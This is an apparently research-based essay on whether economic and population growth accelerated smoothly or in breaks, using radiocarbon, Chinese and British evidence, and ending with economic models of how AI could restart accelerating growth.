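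The third bias comes from uneven sampling. A well-funded research project may date dozens of samples from one site, while a rescue dig at a similar site pays for one or two. Archaeologists usually merge dates from the same site that are close in time. As *Modifiable reporting unit problems and time series of long-term human activity* explains, merging reduces the bias but gives a large settlement the same weight as a small one. This equal weighting is a serious problem when people move from scattered farms into villages.

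### Growth rates of foragers and farmers

Zahid and colleagues found that the forager population of Wyoming and Colorado grew by 0.041% a year (plus or minus 0.003 points) between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, doubling about every 1,700 years. It stayed within a factor of 1.5 of the trend about 90% of the time, but over single centuries it often grew or shrank at more than ten times the long-run rate. Europeans who were farming or taking up farming in the same millennia had a similar long-run growth rate, as did the populations of Australia and of North America as a whole.

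If these estimates are right, farming did not permanently raise population growth. That fits poorly with Hanson's estimate that the economy grew 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and with Kremer's theory that larger populations grow faster, since the growth rate seems to have stayed the same while population rose. It fits best with theories in which growth was steady until industrialization.

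The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, however. Zahid and colleagues checked their rate against world population estimates that do not use radiocarbon. Those estimates come from the compilers of HYDE, who relied on other people's guesses and extrapolated curves for early dates. The study also compares foragers in one place with farmers in another. People had reached the Americas only a few thousand years earlier at most, so some of the early growth there may have come from people spreading into empty land.

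Population growth must also have been slower than 0.04% a year for most of the human past, because working backward at that rate from a billion people in 1800 gives only about two people 50,000 years ago. Dow and Reed (2008), in *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture*, review studies of particular regions and conclude that growth rates before farming typically centred on zero. In their account, population followed the climate, and better techniques had little effect, if any.

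World population totals for the years before farming rise slowly, but Dow and Reed point out that totals calculated from area and density rise whenever people settle a new continent, even if their techniques stay the same. This matters because the case for continuous acceleration requires some growth, however slow, before farming.

Recorded forager populations have grown much faster than the archaeological rates suggest. Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2020), in *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?*, list rates of 0.26% a year for the Dobe !Kung of southern Africa, 1.6% for the Hadza of Tanzania and 2% for the Ache of Paraguay. Even at 1%, a hundred people would become billions in under 2,000 years. Tax records of the Sámi in northern Norway and Finland from the sixteenth century onward show why this didn't happen. Their numbers grew by 1–3%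 a year in good periods and crashed in between, sometimes because of war and sometimes probably because game ran out.

Tallavaara and Jørgensen tested whether radiocarbon dates could detect short-term population swings. They simulated a population of foragers that rose and fell every 50 to 100 years, then drew 5,000 simulated radiocarbon dates from it. The resulting curve missed the swings and followed only the long-run average, which depended on how much food the environment produced.

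Kremer's theory concerns changes over many centuries, so the long-run average is the right quantity for testing it. But the simulation suggests that foragers' growth of 0.04% a year may reflect a milder climate after the Ice Age rather than better techniques. Foragers and farmers could therefore have had the same growth rate for different reasons.

### What happened when farming began

Studies with a finer time scale often find a burst of growth when farming arrived, followed by a halt or a decline. *Explaining population booms and busts in Mid-Holocene Europe* reports that in most regions of Europe between about 7000 and 3000 BCE, populations boomed after the first farmers came and declined within a few hundred years. Further booms and busts followed, though the overall trend was upward. In the central Mediterranean, *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet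 and population dynamics* dates the start of the boom to about 8,100 years ago and its peak to 600 years later. In Kyushu, Japan, growth changed about a century after the first rice farming, according to *A Bayesian approach for fitting and comparing demographic growth models*.

Skeletons provide a separate check, because a larger share of children in a cemetery usually indicates a higher birth rate. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* finds no trend in this share among foragers. After farming began, the share rose for about 720 years and then stayed fairly stable for nearly a thousand. The median share was 0.27 among farmers and 0.16 among foragers.

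A higher birth rate does not necessarily mean faster growth, because the death rate may also have risen, and cemeteries do not show the death rate. By one estimate, farming women had about two more births each than foraging women. Zahid and colleagues calculate that 4.11 births per woman would produce growth of 0.04% a year at the death rates of recent foragers, and that 0.04 more births per woman would double that growth rate. At the same death rates, two extra births would raise growth to about 1.6% a year, enough to double the population every 44 years. No early farming population grew that fast for long, so deaths must have risen almost as much as births.

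In eastern North America, population growth came before farming. Archaeology Magazine's *Study Suggests Population Growth Spurred Plant Domestication* (2016) reports that Elic Weitzel and Brian Codding used more than 3,500 radiocarbon dates to reconstruct the region's population. The population nearly doubled about 6,900 years ago and kept growing rapidly until 5,200 years ago, shortly before people there domesticated plants. This order fits theories in which more people lead to new techniques, including Boserup's idea that crowding forces people to find more food.

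In *Positive feedbacks in deep-time transitions of human populations*, a study of eight world regions, Lima, Gayo and colleagues (2024) make a stronger claim for feedback from population to growth. They found that growth came in waves lasting 365 years on average, among both foragers and farmers. Within each wave, growth first sped up as the population rose, then slowed as people competed for resources. The researchers consider the Industrial Revolution another such wave, powered by fossil fuels.

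The way they chose the waves weakens this result. They fitted their model to periods of uninterrupted growth. In such a period, growth has to rise from zero and return to zero, so it will speed up and then slow down whatever the cause. They also smoothed the curves over 200 years, which makes any brief jump look gradual. And a feedback that stops after four centuries doesn't show that later waves were faster than earlier ones.

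Lima and colleagues estimate that the main upward shift in growth came about 10,400 years ago in the Middle East, 6,400 in Europe, 5,700 in East Asia and 2,300 in Australia, where people did not farm. If each region changed only once, from slow to faster growth, but at different times, world growth would rise in many small steps and look like a continuous acceleration. A gradual rise in world growth therefore wouldn't prove that a larger world population caused it.

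*The long-term expansion and recession of human populations* (Freeman, Robinson and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation for both the long growth and the busts. New ways of producing food allow roughly exponential growth for thousands of years, but the gains from each eventually run out. Societies that eat more carbohydrates can then suffer large declines, because the damage they do to their resources takes time to appear.

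### Genetic evidence and Chinese records

Geneticists can estimate past population sizes from the DNA of living people. Any two people's family lines eventually lead back to a common ancestor, and they tend to meet sooner in a small population. The number of lines that meet in each period therefore indicates how many people were alive. But the estimates depend on uncertain assumptions about mutation and migration. Zahid and colleagues describe the findings on farming as contradictory, but cite two recent analyses in which populations began to expand before farming. Genetic evidence currently does little to settle whether growth sped up.

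China has the longest series of actual population counts. The Han dynasty's census of 2 CE recorded nearly 60 million people. Historians put the population at around 100 million in about 1100, under the Song dynasty, but the Ming dynasty's registers of 1393 again list about 60 million. Taken literally, the counts of 2 CE and 1393 show no growth in almost 1,400 years. By 1850 China had more than 400 million people.

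The Ming registers probably missed many people, and the empire's borders changed, so the true growth rate before 1400 was probably somewhat above zero. Garfinkel writes that the best-grounded data sets are "at least weakly in tension" with hyperbolic growth. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who defended continuous acceleration in reply to him, considers the Chinese series the only one that could count as evidence on its own. But he expects Roodman's model, which includes lasting shocks, to fit that series better than a few periods of steady growth would. Neither ran that test in their exchange, and it might not settle much because the swings in the series are large and few.

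For earlier periods, archaeologists can count settlements. *Study on the spatiotemporal distribution of Neolithic settlement clusters* reports that people in China's Dongting Lake basin founded a new settlement about every 15 years at first, then every 10, every 5 and every 3. Steady exponential growth would also shorten the gaps between new settlements, so the shorter gaps alone don't show that growth sped up. The pace rose by factors of 1.5, 2 and 1.6 from one stage to the next, and these factors show no clear upward trend.

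### Temporary rises in income

Some societies also became richer for a time. The best-known examples are Italy under the early Roman Empire and China under the Song, which had large cities, extensive trade, paper money and a big iron industry. The sociologist Jack Goldstone calls such periods efflorescences. Output per person could therefore rise before 1500, but in both places the gains eventually stopped.

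A Malthusian economy can have a boom that lasts two centuries. If land's share of output is one-third, the population has to grow 3.4-fold to cancel a 50% rise in income per person. Even at a rapid 0.5% a year, that takes about 240 years. Such booms are evidence against the idea that nothing changed before industry, but they would be evidence against the Malthusian account only if income stayed high after the population had had time to catch up.

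They also make long-run trends harder to measure. Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska (2025), in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*, say that almost a quarter of the world's people lived in the Roman Empire. If income per person there had risen by half over 200 years, starting from the world average, world output would have gained about 12%, or 0.06% a year. That is faster than world population grew on average before 1500, but the empire's later decline would have cancelled the gain.

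If feedback was strong, a boom should have led to further growth, because a larger economy innovates faster. The end of these booms is therefore easier to explain if something limited growth. Garfinkel thinks that if growth was not hyperbolic, it most likely varied irregularly within each era, with a rough upper limit on how fast economies could grow. But a noisy acceleration would also produce a few booms that ended, and historians chose these examples partly because they ended.

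### Why fitted curves disagree

Researchers have fitted very different curves to the world population tables. Yakovenko used HYDE's figures and found exponential growth from 10,000 to 3000 BCE, with a time constant of 2,800 years, the time in which population grows about 2.7-fold. (His abstract gives 2,080 years, but the paper's other numbers match 2,800.) For the whole period up to 1700 he uses

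growth rate of N = (1/2,800) × (1 + N / 390 million)

When the population, N, is small, growth is close to a constant 0.036% a year. By the time N reaches 390 million, growth has doubled. His formula combines steady growth with Kremer's feedback, which has little effect until late.

Nielsen (2015) used other compilations in *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years* and found three periods of hyperbolic growth: 10,000 to 500 BCE, 500 to 1200 CE and 1400 to 1950. He attributes the gap between 1200 and 1400 to the Mongol conquests, the Black Death and several famines, and denies that population growth ever stagnated or that the Industrial Revolution sped it up. *Global population* instead divides the early record into two periods of exponential growth, with a jump in the growth rate around 4800 BCE. The table shows growth rates in percent a year, calculated from the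 published formulas.

| Fit | 10,000 BCE | 3000 BCE | 500 BCE | 1000 CE | 1500 CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yakovenko | 0.036 | 0.040 | 0.049 | 0.067 | 0.081 |
| Nielsen | 0.010 | 0.035 | 0.25 | 0.099 | 0.19 |
| *Global population* | 0.011 | 0.067 | – | – | – |

The difference comes mainly from the population estimates for the middle of the period. Yakovenko's curve starts at about 3.6 million people and Nielsen's at about 4.6 million, and both reach between 110 and 150 million by 500 BCE. But for 3000 BCE, Yakovenko's gives 49 million and Nielsen's only 16 million. Growth was nearly steady if the higher number is right, but sped up sharply if the lower one is. No count of people exists for that date, and compilers estimated the population in different ways.

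The method of fitting also matters. Nielsen plots one divided by the population, which turns hyperbolic growth into a straight line. On that scale, the rise from 4 to 5 million people covers the same distance as the rise from 20 million to infinity. How straight the line looks before 500 BCE therefore depends mostly on the earliest and least reliable figures. For the early millennia, Yakovenko uses a logarithmic scale, on which growth at a constant percentage rate is a straight line and equal percentage changes cover equal distances.

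Each researcher also chose where one stretch ended and the next began. Nielsen's first curve would have reached infinity in about 103 BCE, so the growth rate has to fall by three-quarters between 500 BCE and 500 CE, even though the population rises from about 114 million to 190 million. On his curves, the growth rate doesn't return to its 500 BCE level until about 1640. Each stretch may be hyperbolic, but the record as a whole then contradicts a single rule that more people always mean faster growth.

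Some fitted growth rates reproduce what the compilers of the population data assumed. The second growth rate in *Global population*, 0.067% a year, is almost exactly one doubling per thousand years, which is the rate McEvedy and Jones assumed for most of that period. The steady early growth that Yakovenko finds may also come from HYDE's methods for filling gaps in the data. Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues find two periods of exponential growth, as *Global population* does, but they put the change between them around 5500 BCE. In their account, population then levelled off at about 200 million for more than 500 years in Roman times, and growth sped up again from about 500 CE.

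Yakovenko also finds a break near 1700, when the growth rate for a given population rises about fourfold, from 0.09% to 0.39% a year. He attributes the break to industry and fossil fuels. This explanation can't account for the start of the change because, as Garfinkel points out, coal mattered little to world growth until the nineteenth century. But the break suggests that growth after 1700 can't be explained just by extending the weak feedback that came before it.

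### The exchange between Garfinkel and Christiano

Christiano at first thought the population record showed a clear acceleration before 1500. If population grew fivefold between 1 CE and 1700, the same growth rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it 13,000-fold. Nobody believes it grew that much, so growth must have sped up.

The argument depends on the population figure for 1 CE, which he accepts could be wrong by a factor of two or more. If population only doubled between 1 CE and 1500, growth at the same rate would mean a hundredfold rise over the previous 10,000 years, which is quite plausible. He therefore provisionally agrees with Garfinkel that we can't tell from the figures for 1 to 1500 CE whether growth was speeding up.

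They disagree about what evidence remains without those figures. Christiano argues that dropping them removes one piece of evidence for continuous acceleration but also one of the main pieces against it, since growth between 1 and 1500 was slower than the theory predicts. Growth was still much slower before 10,000 BCE than after, and it clearly sped up after 1500. He estimates that changes between 10,000 BCE and 1500 make up about a third of the evidence for choosing between continuous acceleration and a series of steady eras. Without that third, he favors the theory he already found simpler.

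Garfinkel replies that the rise after 1500 does little to show which view is right, because a transition lasting a few centuries would also look like acceleration. He adds that the exact shape of the rise is uncertain, since estimates for most of the world before 1800 are still guesses. Even in the 1970s, estimates of China's then-current population differed by up to 15%.

Garfinkel and Christiano also disagree about the radiocarbon evidence. Garfinkel thinks there is about a one-in-three chance that it is almost useless for this question. Christiano trusts it less, because what people left behind changed when their way of life did. He also objects that each regional study finds a break at a different event, and that continuously accelerating growth with random variation often looks like two periods of steady growth. Garfinkel answers that the studies usually link the break to the start of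 intensive farming. But he admits that archaeologists may have called farming "intensive" because the population grew.

Garfinkel has the stronger argument about the growth record. He and Christiano agree that growth accelerated after 1500, so that acceleration can't replace the missing evidence of acceleration before then. Christiano is right that poor data don't refute his view, especially a version with weak feedback and large shocks. But neither the population tables nor the radiocarbon curves show the sustained rise in growth that this version predicts, so the case for it before 1500 has to rest on Kremer's theory and on indirect evidence such as the isolated regions.

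## How fast growth changed in Britain's Industrial Revolution

All sides in this dispute agree that growth sped up after 1500, but they disagree about how suddenly. A sharp break would favour a one-time change or a new growth mode, while a gradual rise would favour continuous acceleration. Britain is the best place to look because it industrialised first and its landlords, churches and tax collectors left detailed records from the thirteenth century onward.

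### National accounts back to 1270

The economic historian Stephen Broadberry and four colleagues used these records to estimate output for every year from 1270 to 1870, for England up to 1700 and for Great Britain after that. *British Economic Growth, 1270-1870* (Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues, 2010) gives a preliminary version of the estimates, which the team later expanded into a book.

The researchers estimated farming, industry and services separately. For crops, they multiplied the area sown by the yield. In the first decade of the fourteenth century, English farmers sowed about 2.43 million acres of wheat and harvested 8 bushels an acre, net of seed, which gives 19.4 million bushels. The yields come from the accounts of medieval estates and, for later periods, from inventories of dead farmers' property and then farmers' own accounts. For livestock, they multiplied the number of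 animals by the share that produced milk, meat or wool and by the yield of each.

The industrial estimates use tin taxes, wool exports, blast furnace records and counts of new book titles. The estimates for services use government revenue, shipping and trade. To combine the three sectors, the researchers started from a detailed table of the British economy in 1841 and worked out each sector's share of output in earlier periods, as Broadberry explains in *The Industrial Revolution and the Great Divergence*.

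Some of the figures still rest on assumptions. Farm records are missing between 1492 and 1553, so the researchers inferred food output from wages and prices. They also assumed that before 1700 housing and domestic service grew only as fast as population, which rules out any rise in output per person in these sectors. The two made up about a sixth of total output in 1700.

The table shows average growth in percent a year. The first, third and fourth rows combine shorter periods from the accounts.

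| Period | Output | Population | Income per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| England, 1270s–1340s | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| 1340s–1400s | −0.60 | −1.33 | 0.73 |
| 1400s–1550s | 0.18 | 0.27 | −0.09 |
| 1550s–1650s | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| 1650s–1690s | 0.48 | −0.08 | 0.57 |
| Great Britain, 1700s–1760s | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| 1760s–1780s | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| 1780s–1800s | 1.66 | 1.10 | 0.56 |
| 1800s–1830s | 1.86 | 1.44 | 0.42 |
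| 1830s–1860s | 2.40 | 1.21 | 1.20 |

English income per person more than doubled between 1270 and 1700. Most of the gain came while population was falling, after the Black Death and again in the late seventeenth century. After 1700, by contrast, income and population rose together for more than a century and a half.

Output growth rose in every period after 1700, but until the 1830s most of the increase came from faster population growth. Output grew 1.34 percentage points faster in the early nineteenth century than in the early eighteenth, and population growth accounts for 1.13 points of that increase. Income per person grew more slowly between the 1800s and the 1830s than in the late seventeenth century. Only after 1830 did it clearly grow faster than it had before.

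Even the fastest British growth of the period was modest by later standards. *The Industrial Revolution Was Slower Than You Think* (Rinehart 2026) puts it at 2.3% a year, about the same as American growth between 2000 and 2025.

### From a sharp take-off to a slow one

In 1962 Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that British income per person began to rise quickly after about 1785. The economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley challenged their estimates in the 1980s. Wrigley (2003), in *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution*, calculates that output per person rose by 87% between 1760 and 1831 (0.9% a year) according to Deane and Cole, but by only 29% (0.4% a year) according to Crafts. The newer accounts put the rise at about 26% between 1760 and 1830, close to Crafts's figure.

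One correction concerned how to weight different industries. An older index of industrial output, by Walther Hoffmann, had data for only 56% of industry. Hoffmann scaled up the weights of the industries he could measure until they added up to 100%, which gave cotton and iron almost twice their true weight. Because these two were growing far faster than other industries, the index overstated industrial growth.

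Suppose cotton and iron make up 12% of industry and grow by 6% a year, while everything else grows by 1%. Industry as a whole then grows by 1.6% a year. If an index includes cotton and iron but covers only 56% of industry, their weight in it rises to 21% (12/56), and the index grows by 2.1%. Crafts and Harley kept cotton and iron at their true weight and scaled up only the weights of the other industries.

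*The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2019) explains that Deane and Cole made growth in the early nineteenth century look too fast by converting money incomes into real output with an unsuitable price index. They also assumed that each person in the eighteenth century ate a constant amount of grain, although incomes and prices were changing. Crafts instead estimated how much people would have bought at those incomes and prices.

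These revisions did not change the estimated size of the economy in the mid-nineteenth century, so if growth up to that point was slower, the economy must have started out larger. By Wrigley's calculation, Crafts's growth rates imply that British output in 1760 was about 60% higher than Deane and Cole had supposed. Other evidence suggests that England was unusual before it had many factories. In 1800 only about 40% of its male workers were in farming, compared with 65–80% in most of continental Europe.

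The revision lowered estimates of growth in productivity (output from given inputs) even more than estimates of growth in output. For 1801 to 1830, the older estimate of productivity growth was 1.3% a year and Crafts's is 0.19%. He also cites an estimate that steam power added no more than 0.014 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1760 and 1830. New machines changed a few industries quickly, but those industries were a small part of the economy.

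Later research has reversed a little of the revision. In *Productivity Growth during the British Industrial Revolution*, Crafts reports that industry already employed more people in the mid-eighteenth century than researchers in the 1980s had assumed. Fewer workers therefore moved into industry afterwards, and output per industrial worker must have grown faster than he and Harley first thought. It still grew more slowly than earlier writers had claimed.

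### When English productivity began to grow

In a Malthusian economy, wages respond to population as well as to productivity. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, separate the two influences by looking at wages and population together. Their simplest equation is

w = constant + a − α × l

where w, a and l are the logarithms of the real wage, productivity and the number of workers. The number α measures how much wages fall when more people work the same land.

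The estimate of α comes from comparing the 1340s with the 1360s, on the assumption that the Black Death caused nearly all the change in between. The comparison leaves out the 1350s because a law of 1351 tried to hold wages at their old level. The result was 0.70, so 10% more workers would reduce wages by about 7% if productivity stayed the same. If wages fell by only 3% after such an increase, productivity must have risen by about 4%.

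England had almost the same population and wages in 1630 as in 1300. In between, population halved and recovered while wages rose and fell back, so the economy seems to have moved along a fixed curve relating wages to population, with no lasting gain in productivity. It left that curve during the seventeenth century, when wages and population rose together.

This also explains why wages stagnated between about 1730 and 1800, although productivity was rising. Rapid population growth was holding them down.

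Bouscasse and colleagues then estimated when productivity growth changed. The most likely date is 1600, but this is uncertain. In the simplest model, there is a 60% chance that the change came before 1640 and a 73% chance that it came before 1680. The table shows productivity growth in percent per decade under three models.

| Model | Before 1600 | 1600 to about 1810 | After about 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
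| Land and labour only | 0 | 4 | 19 |
| Capital added | 0 | 3 | 16 |
| Capital added, and land becomes less important after 1760 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

In all three models, growth starts around 1600, but the estimates for the nineteenth century differ greatly. The third model, which Bouscasse and colleagues prefer, accounts for the shift to coal, which made the energy supply less dependent on land. Coal supplied half of the energy used in England and Wales in 1700 and 92% in 1850. As land limited production less, population growth lowered wages less, so smaller productivity gains were enough to explain actual wages. How much productivity growth changed after 1800 therefore depends partly on whether one counts the reduced dependence on land as higher productivity.

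That escape also lets wages rise further. If land had kept its pre-industrial importance, productivity growth of 6% per decade would eventually have raised wages about fourfold before population growth stopped the rise. With land's importance at its 1860 level, the same productivity growth would have raised them 19-fold, even without the demographic transition. A modest change in productivity growth could therefore change living standards by a very large amount.

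The method can't show whether the change was gradual. It assumes that productivity grew at three steady average rates, with one change somewhere between 1550 and 1800 and another around 1810, so a smooth acceleration would also appear as two steps. In the preferred model, the 95% ranges for productivity growth in the last two periods overlap, at 1–4% and 3–8% per decade, so even the second step is uncertain.

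The estimate of zero productivity growth before 1600 also does not rule out very slow growth. Kremer's population figures imply productivity growth of about 0.4% per decade between 1200 and 1500, which is within the estimate's margin of error.

The national accounts are harder to reconcile with zero growth. In them, English income per person rises from $739 in 1300 to $1,126 in 1600, although the population was only slightly smaller in 1600. Broadberry and colleagues attribute the gap between rising incomes and stagnant daily wages mainly to people working more days per year. But in the estimates Bouscasse and colleagues use, days worked fell after the Black Death and didn't recover until the early seventeenth century, so longer working years can't explain much of the rise between 1300 and 1600. A later version of the accounts, *British Economic Growth, 1270-1870*, by Broadberry, Campbell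 and colleagues, also questions whether the recorded daily wages were typical. Whether England became richer before 1600 remains unsettled.

### Clark's later and sharper break

The economic historian Gregory Clark dates the change two centuries later. In *The Industrial Revolution* (2014), he says productivity growth rose from nearly zero to nearly 1% a year, apparently within 50 years of 1800. In a 2024 chapter with the same main title, he again puts growth near zero before 1800 and at modern rates by 1860.

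Clark measures productivity from what workers, landowners and owners of capital earned. If wages, rents and returns on capital all rise faster than prices, the economy must be producing more from the same resources. Oddly, his series shows English productivity no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, because it falls a long way before 1600 and then recovers. Bouscasse and colleagues instead find that productivity nearly doubled between 1500 and 1850. Robert Allen separately estimates that farm productivity rose by 162% over the same period.

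Clark wrote that such fluctuations are "quite inexplicable" unless they are measurement error. Bouscasse and colleagues traced part of the fall in his best-known series to a calculation mistake between 1540 and 1550, which Clark later corrected. Broadberry also rejects Clark's income estimates because they assume that people worked the same number of days each year. That objection matters less for when growth started, since Bouscasse and colleagues still find a start around 1600 when they allow days worked to vary.

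The earlier date is better supported, but the evidence for it depends partly on Clark's data. Bouscasse and colleagues use his wage series and, for the years before 1540, his population data. They also assume that wages reflect what an extra worker produced. If employers lost some of their power to underpay workers, wages would have risen for that reason too, and the method would count some of the rise as productivity growth. Bouscasse and colleagues expect this error to be small because employers probably lost that power slowly.

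### Slow within a lifetime, sudden over ten thousand years

British output growth rose from about 0.5% a year in the early eighteenth century to 2.4% in the mid-nineteenth. That is an average increase of 0.16 percentage points per decade over roughly 120 years, so small that a single bad harvest would have hidden it from people at the time. Yet 120 years is only 1% of the time since 10,000 BCE, and at the usual growth rate of Hanson's farming era, output would have risen by less than a tenth in those 120 years.

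A fairer test is how much growth sped up for each doubling of the economy, because the feedback theories predict this. British output grew about fivefold over those 120 years. With a feedback exponent of 0.55, Roodman's estimate for the world, the growth rate should have risen about 2.4-fold, to 1.3% a year, but it rose 4.6-fold. Between the 1550s and the 1760s, output more than tripled, but its growth rate didn't rise at all.

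This pattern looks more like a break than a smooth acceleration, which is consistent with output in 1820 being surprisingly high given Roodman's model. But the test is imperfect, because England's population was still recovering from the Black Death in the 1550s, which made early growth unusually fast. Kremer's theory also concerns everyone whose ideas could reach Britain, so a single country's output is not quite the right measure of size.

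### Why the world total changed more slowly

Britain was a small part of the world economy, so a change in its growth rate at first made little difference to world growth. The table below illustrates this with a hypothetical leading region that produces 3% of world output in 1700 and grows at the British rates from the national accounts. The rest of the world is assumed to grow by 0.3% a year throughout.

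| Period | Growth of the leader (% a year) | Leader's share at the start | Growth of the world total (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–1760 | 0.52 | 3.0% | 0.31 |
| 1760–1780 | 0.89 | 3.4% | 0.32 |
| 1780–1800 | 1.66 | 3.8% | 0.36 |
| 1800–1830 | 1.86 | 5.0% | 0.40 |
| 1830–1870 | 2.40 | 7.7% | 0.54 |

The leader's growth rate rises 4.6-fold, but growth of the total doesn't even double.

The same thing happens if the leader's growth rate changes overnight. Suppose the leader has 3% of world output in 1800 and its growth jumps from 0.3% to 2.4% in a single year. World growth rises only from 0.30% to 0.36%. It is halfway between the leader's old and new rates when the leader produces half of world output, which takes about 165 years. As with the regional shifts before 1500, a gradual rise in world growth can therefore hide a sudden break.

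World growth in Roodman's series rose faster than one would expect from the table. British growth alone could not have produced this increase, so other countries must have contributed much of it as they industrialised. The speed of the world's transition depended largely on how quickly new methods spread, which a theory of why they first appeared in Britain does not explain.

### Which causes fit the dates

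A start around 1600 suggests that growth did not begin with the Glorious Revolution of 1688, though the new institutions may have helped it continue. The revolution gave Parliament more power and, according to those who credit it with starting growth, made property safer. In the simplest model of Bouscasse and colleagues, productivity rose by 34% between 1600 and 1680. After that, it grew by 4.5% per decade, barely faster than the 4.2% per decade of the previous forty years.

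The date fits several other explanations. Printing had spread since 1450, and literacy rose in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Henry VIII had seized and sold the monasteries' land, and many small farmers had gained secure rights to theirs. London grew from 55,000 people in 1520 to 475,000 in 1670, probably because of trade. One theory is that merchants who grew rich from Atlantic commerce then demanded protection for their property, which contributed to the later political changes. Because all of these came within a century or so of 1600, we cannot tell from the date which of them mattered.

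Mokyr's explanation, a new culture of useful knowledge, also fits reasonably well, though it does not imply a precise starting date. Allen's explanation, expensive labour and cheap coal, concerns inventions of the eighteenth century, so it cannot account for growth that began in 1600. It may explain why growth continued and came to rely on coal, but it depends on earlier growth having made British labour expensive. The falling importance of land supports Hansen and Prescott's model, in which factories need no land. But productivity in their model grows at constant rates throughout, which does not match the change around 1600.

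It is also unclear whether the growth that began in 1600 would have lasted without the changes that came after 1760. The Netherlands had expanded similarly earlier. According to Wrigley, the share of its people living in towns of at least 5,000 rose from 25% in 1600 to 34% in 1700, then fell to under 30% by 1800 as the economy stagnated. English productivity grew by 2% per decade between 1600 and 1800, or about half in total. If growth had stopped there, historians would probably group England with Song China and the Netherlands as economies that prospered for two centuries and then stalled.

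## Whether AI could make growth accelerate again

Under most theories of past growth, AI that could do nearly all human work might make growth accelerate again. It could serve as the growing number of inventors in Kremer's theory, the fast-growing sector that starts a new mode in Hanson's, or the cheap substitute for labour in Allen's. Under the steady-growth reading, AI would have to raise growth above the 2% trend, which earlier machines did not do.

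### Machines in the place of people

In a 2021 report for Coefficient Giving, Tom Davidson argued that AI could restore the feedback loop that the demographic transition broke. If AI systems could do research and other work as well as people, extra output could pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas.

In semi-endogenous growth theory, whether growth would then accelerate depends on the returns to capital and to ideas. Suppose the number of workers and the amount of land are fixed, and machines do all the research:

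Y = A × K^a

yearly increase in A = g × Y × A^φ

Y is output, A is the level of technology, and K is everything that output can buy more of, including AI systems. The exponent a is the share of output that K accounts for. The second line is the earlier equation for ideas, with research effort now proportional to output because output pays for it.

If K keeps pace with Y, the first line becomes Y = A × Y^a (leaving out a constant), so Y is proportional to A^(1/(1−a)). A 1% improvement in technology therefore raises output, and with it research effort, by about 1/(1−a) percent. But ideas have also become harder to find, and keeping technology growing at the same rate takes 1−φ percent more effort. Growth accelerates if

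1/(1−a) > 1−φ

The table compares the two sides for the pessimistic American estimate of φ, −2.1, and for a φ of 0.

| Share of output from inputs that output can buy (a) | Extra research effort after a 1% gain in technology | Growth if φ = −2.1 (3.1% needed) | Growth if φ = 0 (1% needed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 1.5% | slows | accelerates |
| 60% | 2.5% | slows | accelerates |
| 68% | 3.1% | steady | accelerates |
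| 80% | 5% | accelerates | accelerates |
| 95% | 20% | accelerates | accelerates |

Capital's share today is about a third. At that share, automating research would be enough to make growth accelerate if φ is 0. If φ is −2.1, machines would also have to take over more than half of the work that people now do in production. The same condition applies to a farming society in Kremer's model, where people rather than machines are the input that grows with output.

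Growth could also rise a great deal without any change in research. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review that they revised in 2025, give a formula for the steady growth rate when machines can do all the work in production:

growth of output = growth of technology / share of inputs that output cannot buy

Suppose technology improves by 1% a year. If inputs that can't be accumulated, such as labor and land, earn two-thirds of income, as they roughly do now, output grows by 1.5% a year. If AI replaces labor and land is the only such input left, with a share of 5%, output grows by 20% a year.

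However, the formula gives the eventual growth rate, which could take a long time to reach. Suppose capital is worth three years of output, and each year a quarter of output goes into new capital and 5% of existing capital wears out. Growth would then start at about 4% a year and take about 80 years to reach 10%. It would rise faster if technology improved faster, or if robots became much cheaper relative to what they produce. Machines that match human workers at today's cost of capital would therefore not be enough to cause explosive growth within a few decades.

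### Thresholds like those of the Industrial Revolution

Hansen and Prescott's factories became profitable once their productivity passed a threshold. Trammell and Korinek describe a similar threshold for robots that can do any job. Building them pays once

capital per worker > cost of replacing one worker × a/(1−a)

where a is capital's share before robots arrive. If replacing one worker takes $1 million of robots and a is one-third, the threshold is $500,000 of capital per worker. An economy with $250,000 per worker, growing by 2% a year, would reach it in about 35 years even if robots never became cheaper, because rising wages make replacing people more worthwhile. As in Hansen and Prescott's model, the break must come eventually if such machines are possible at any price and wages keep rising. The date depends on the price of a machine that does not yet exist.

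Galor (2026) extends his own theory in the same direction in *The Third Great Transition*, a working paper from November. He asks why advances in AI haven't raised productivity growth, and whether stable growth could hide a coming transition as large as those to farming and industry. In the model, AI becomes harder to improve relative to the technological frontier, so AI capability and technology come to grow at the same rate and productivity growth stays stable. But AI capability still rises in absolute terms and eventually reaches a threshold at which AI can innovate without people. The old growth path then disappears, much as the poor steady state does in Galor and Weil's model. AI starts to improve itself, and the economy moves either to a much higher steady growth rate or to growth that accelerates indefinitely.

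Suppose, for illustration, that AI capability and technology both grow by 2% a year and the threshold is twice today's capability. AI would cross it after 35 years, and productivity growth would be the same in year 34 as in year 1. The theory can therefore explain why the statistics show no acceleration, but for the same reason they can't test it. A test would need a separate measure of how close AI is to innovating alone. The threshold is also an assumption, and it matters less if AI takes over research gradually.

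### Automating part of research or all of it

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones treat AI as the latest stage of an automation process that has lasted at least 200 years, from the spinning jenny to computer chips. This view explains how automation can continue while growth stays steady. Suppose a discovery takes 100 hours of human work, and every decade machines replace a fifth of the remaining hours. The human work per discovery falls to 80 hours, then 64, then 51. Each researcher's output rises by a constant 25% a decade, or about 2.3% a year. If ideas also get harder to find, this automation may only offset the difficulty.

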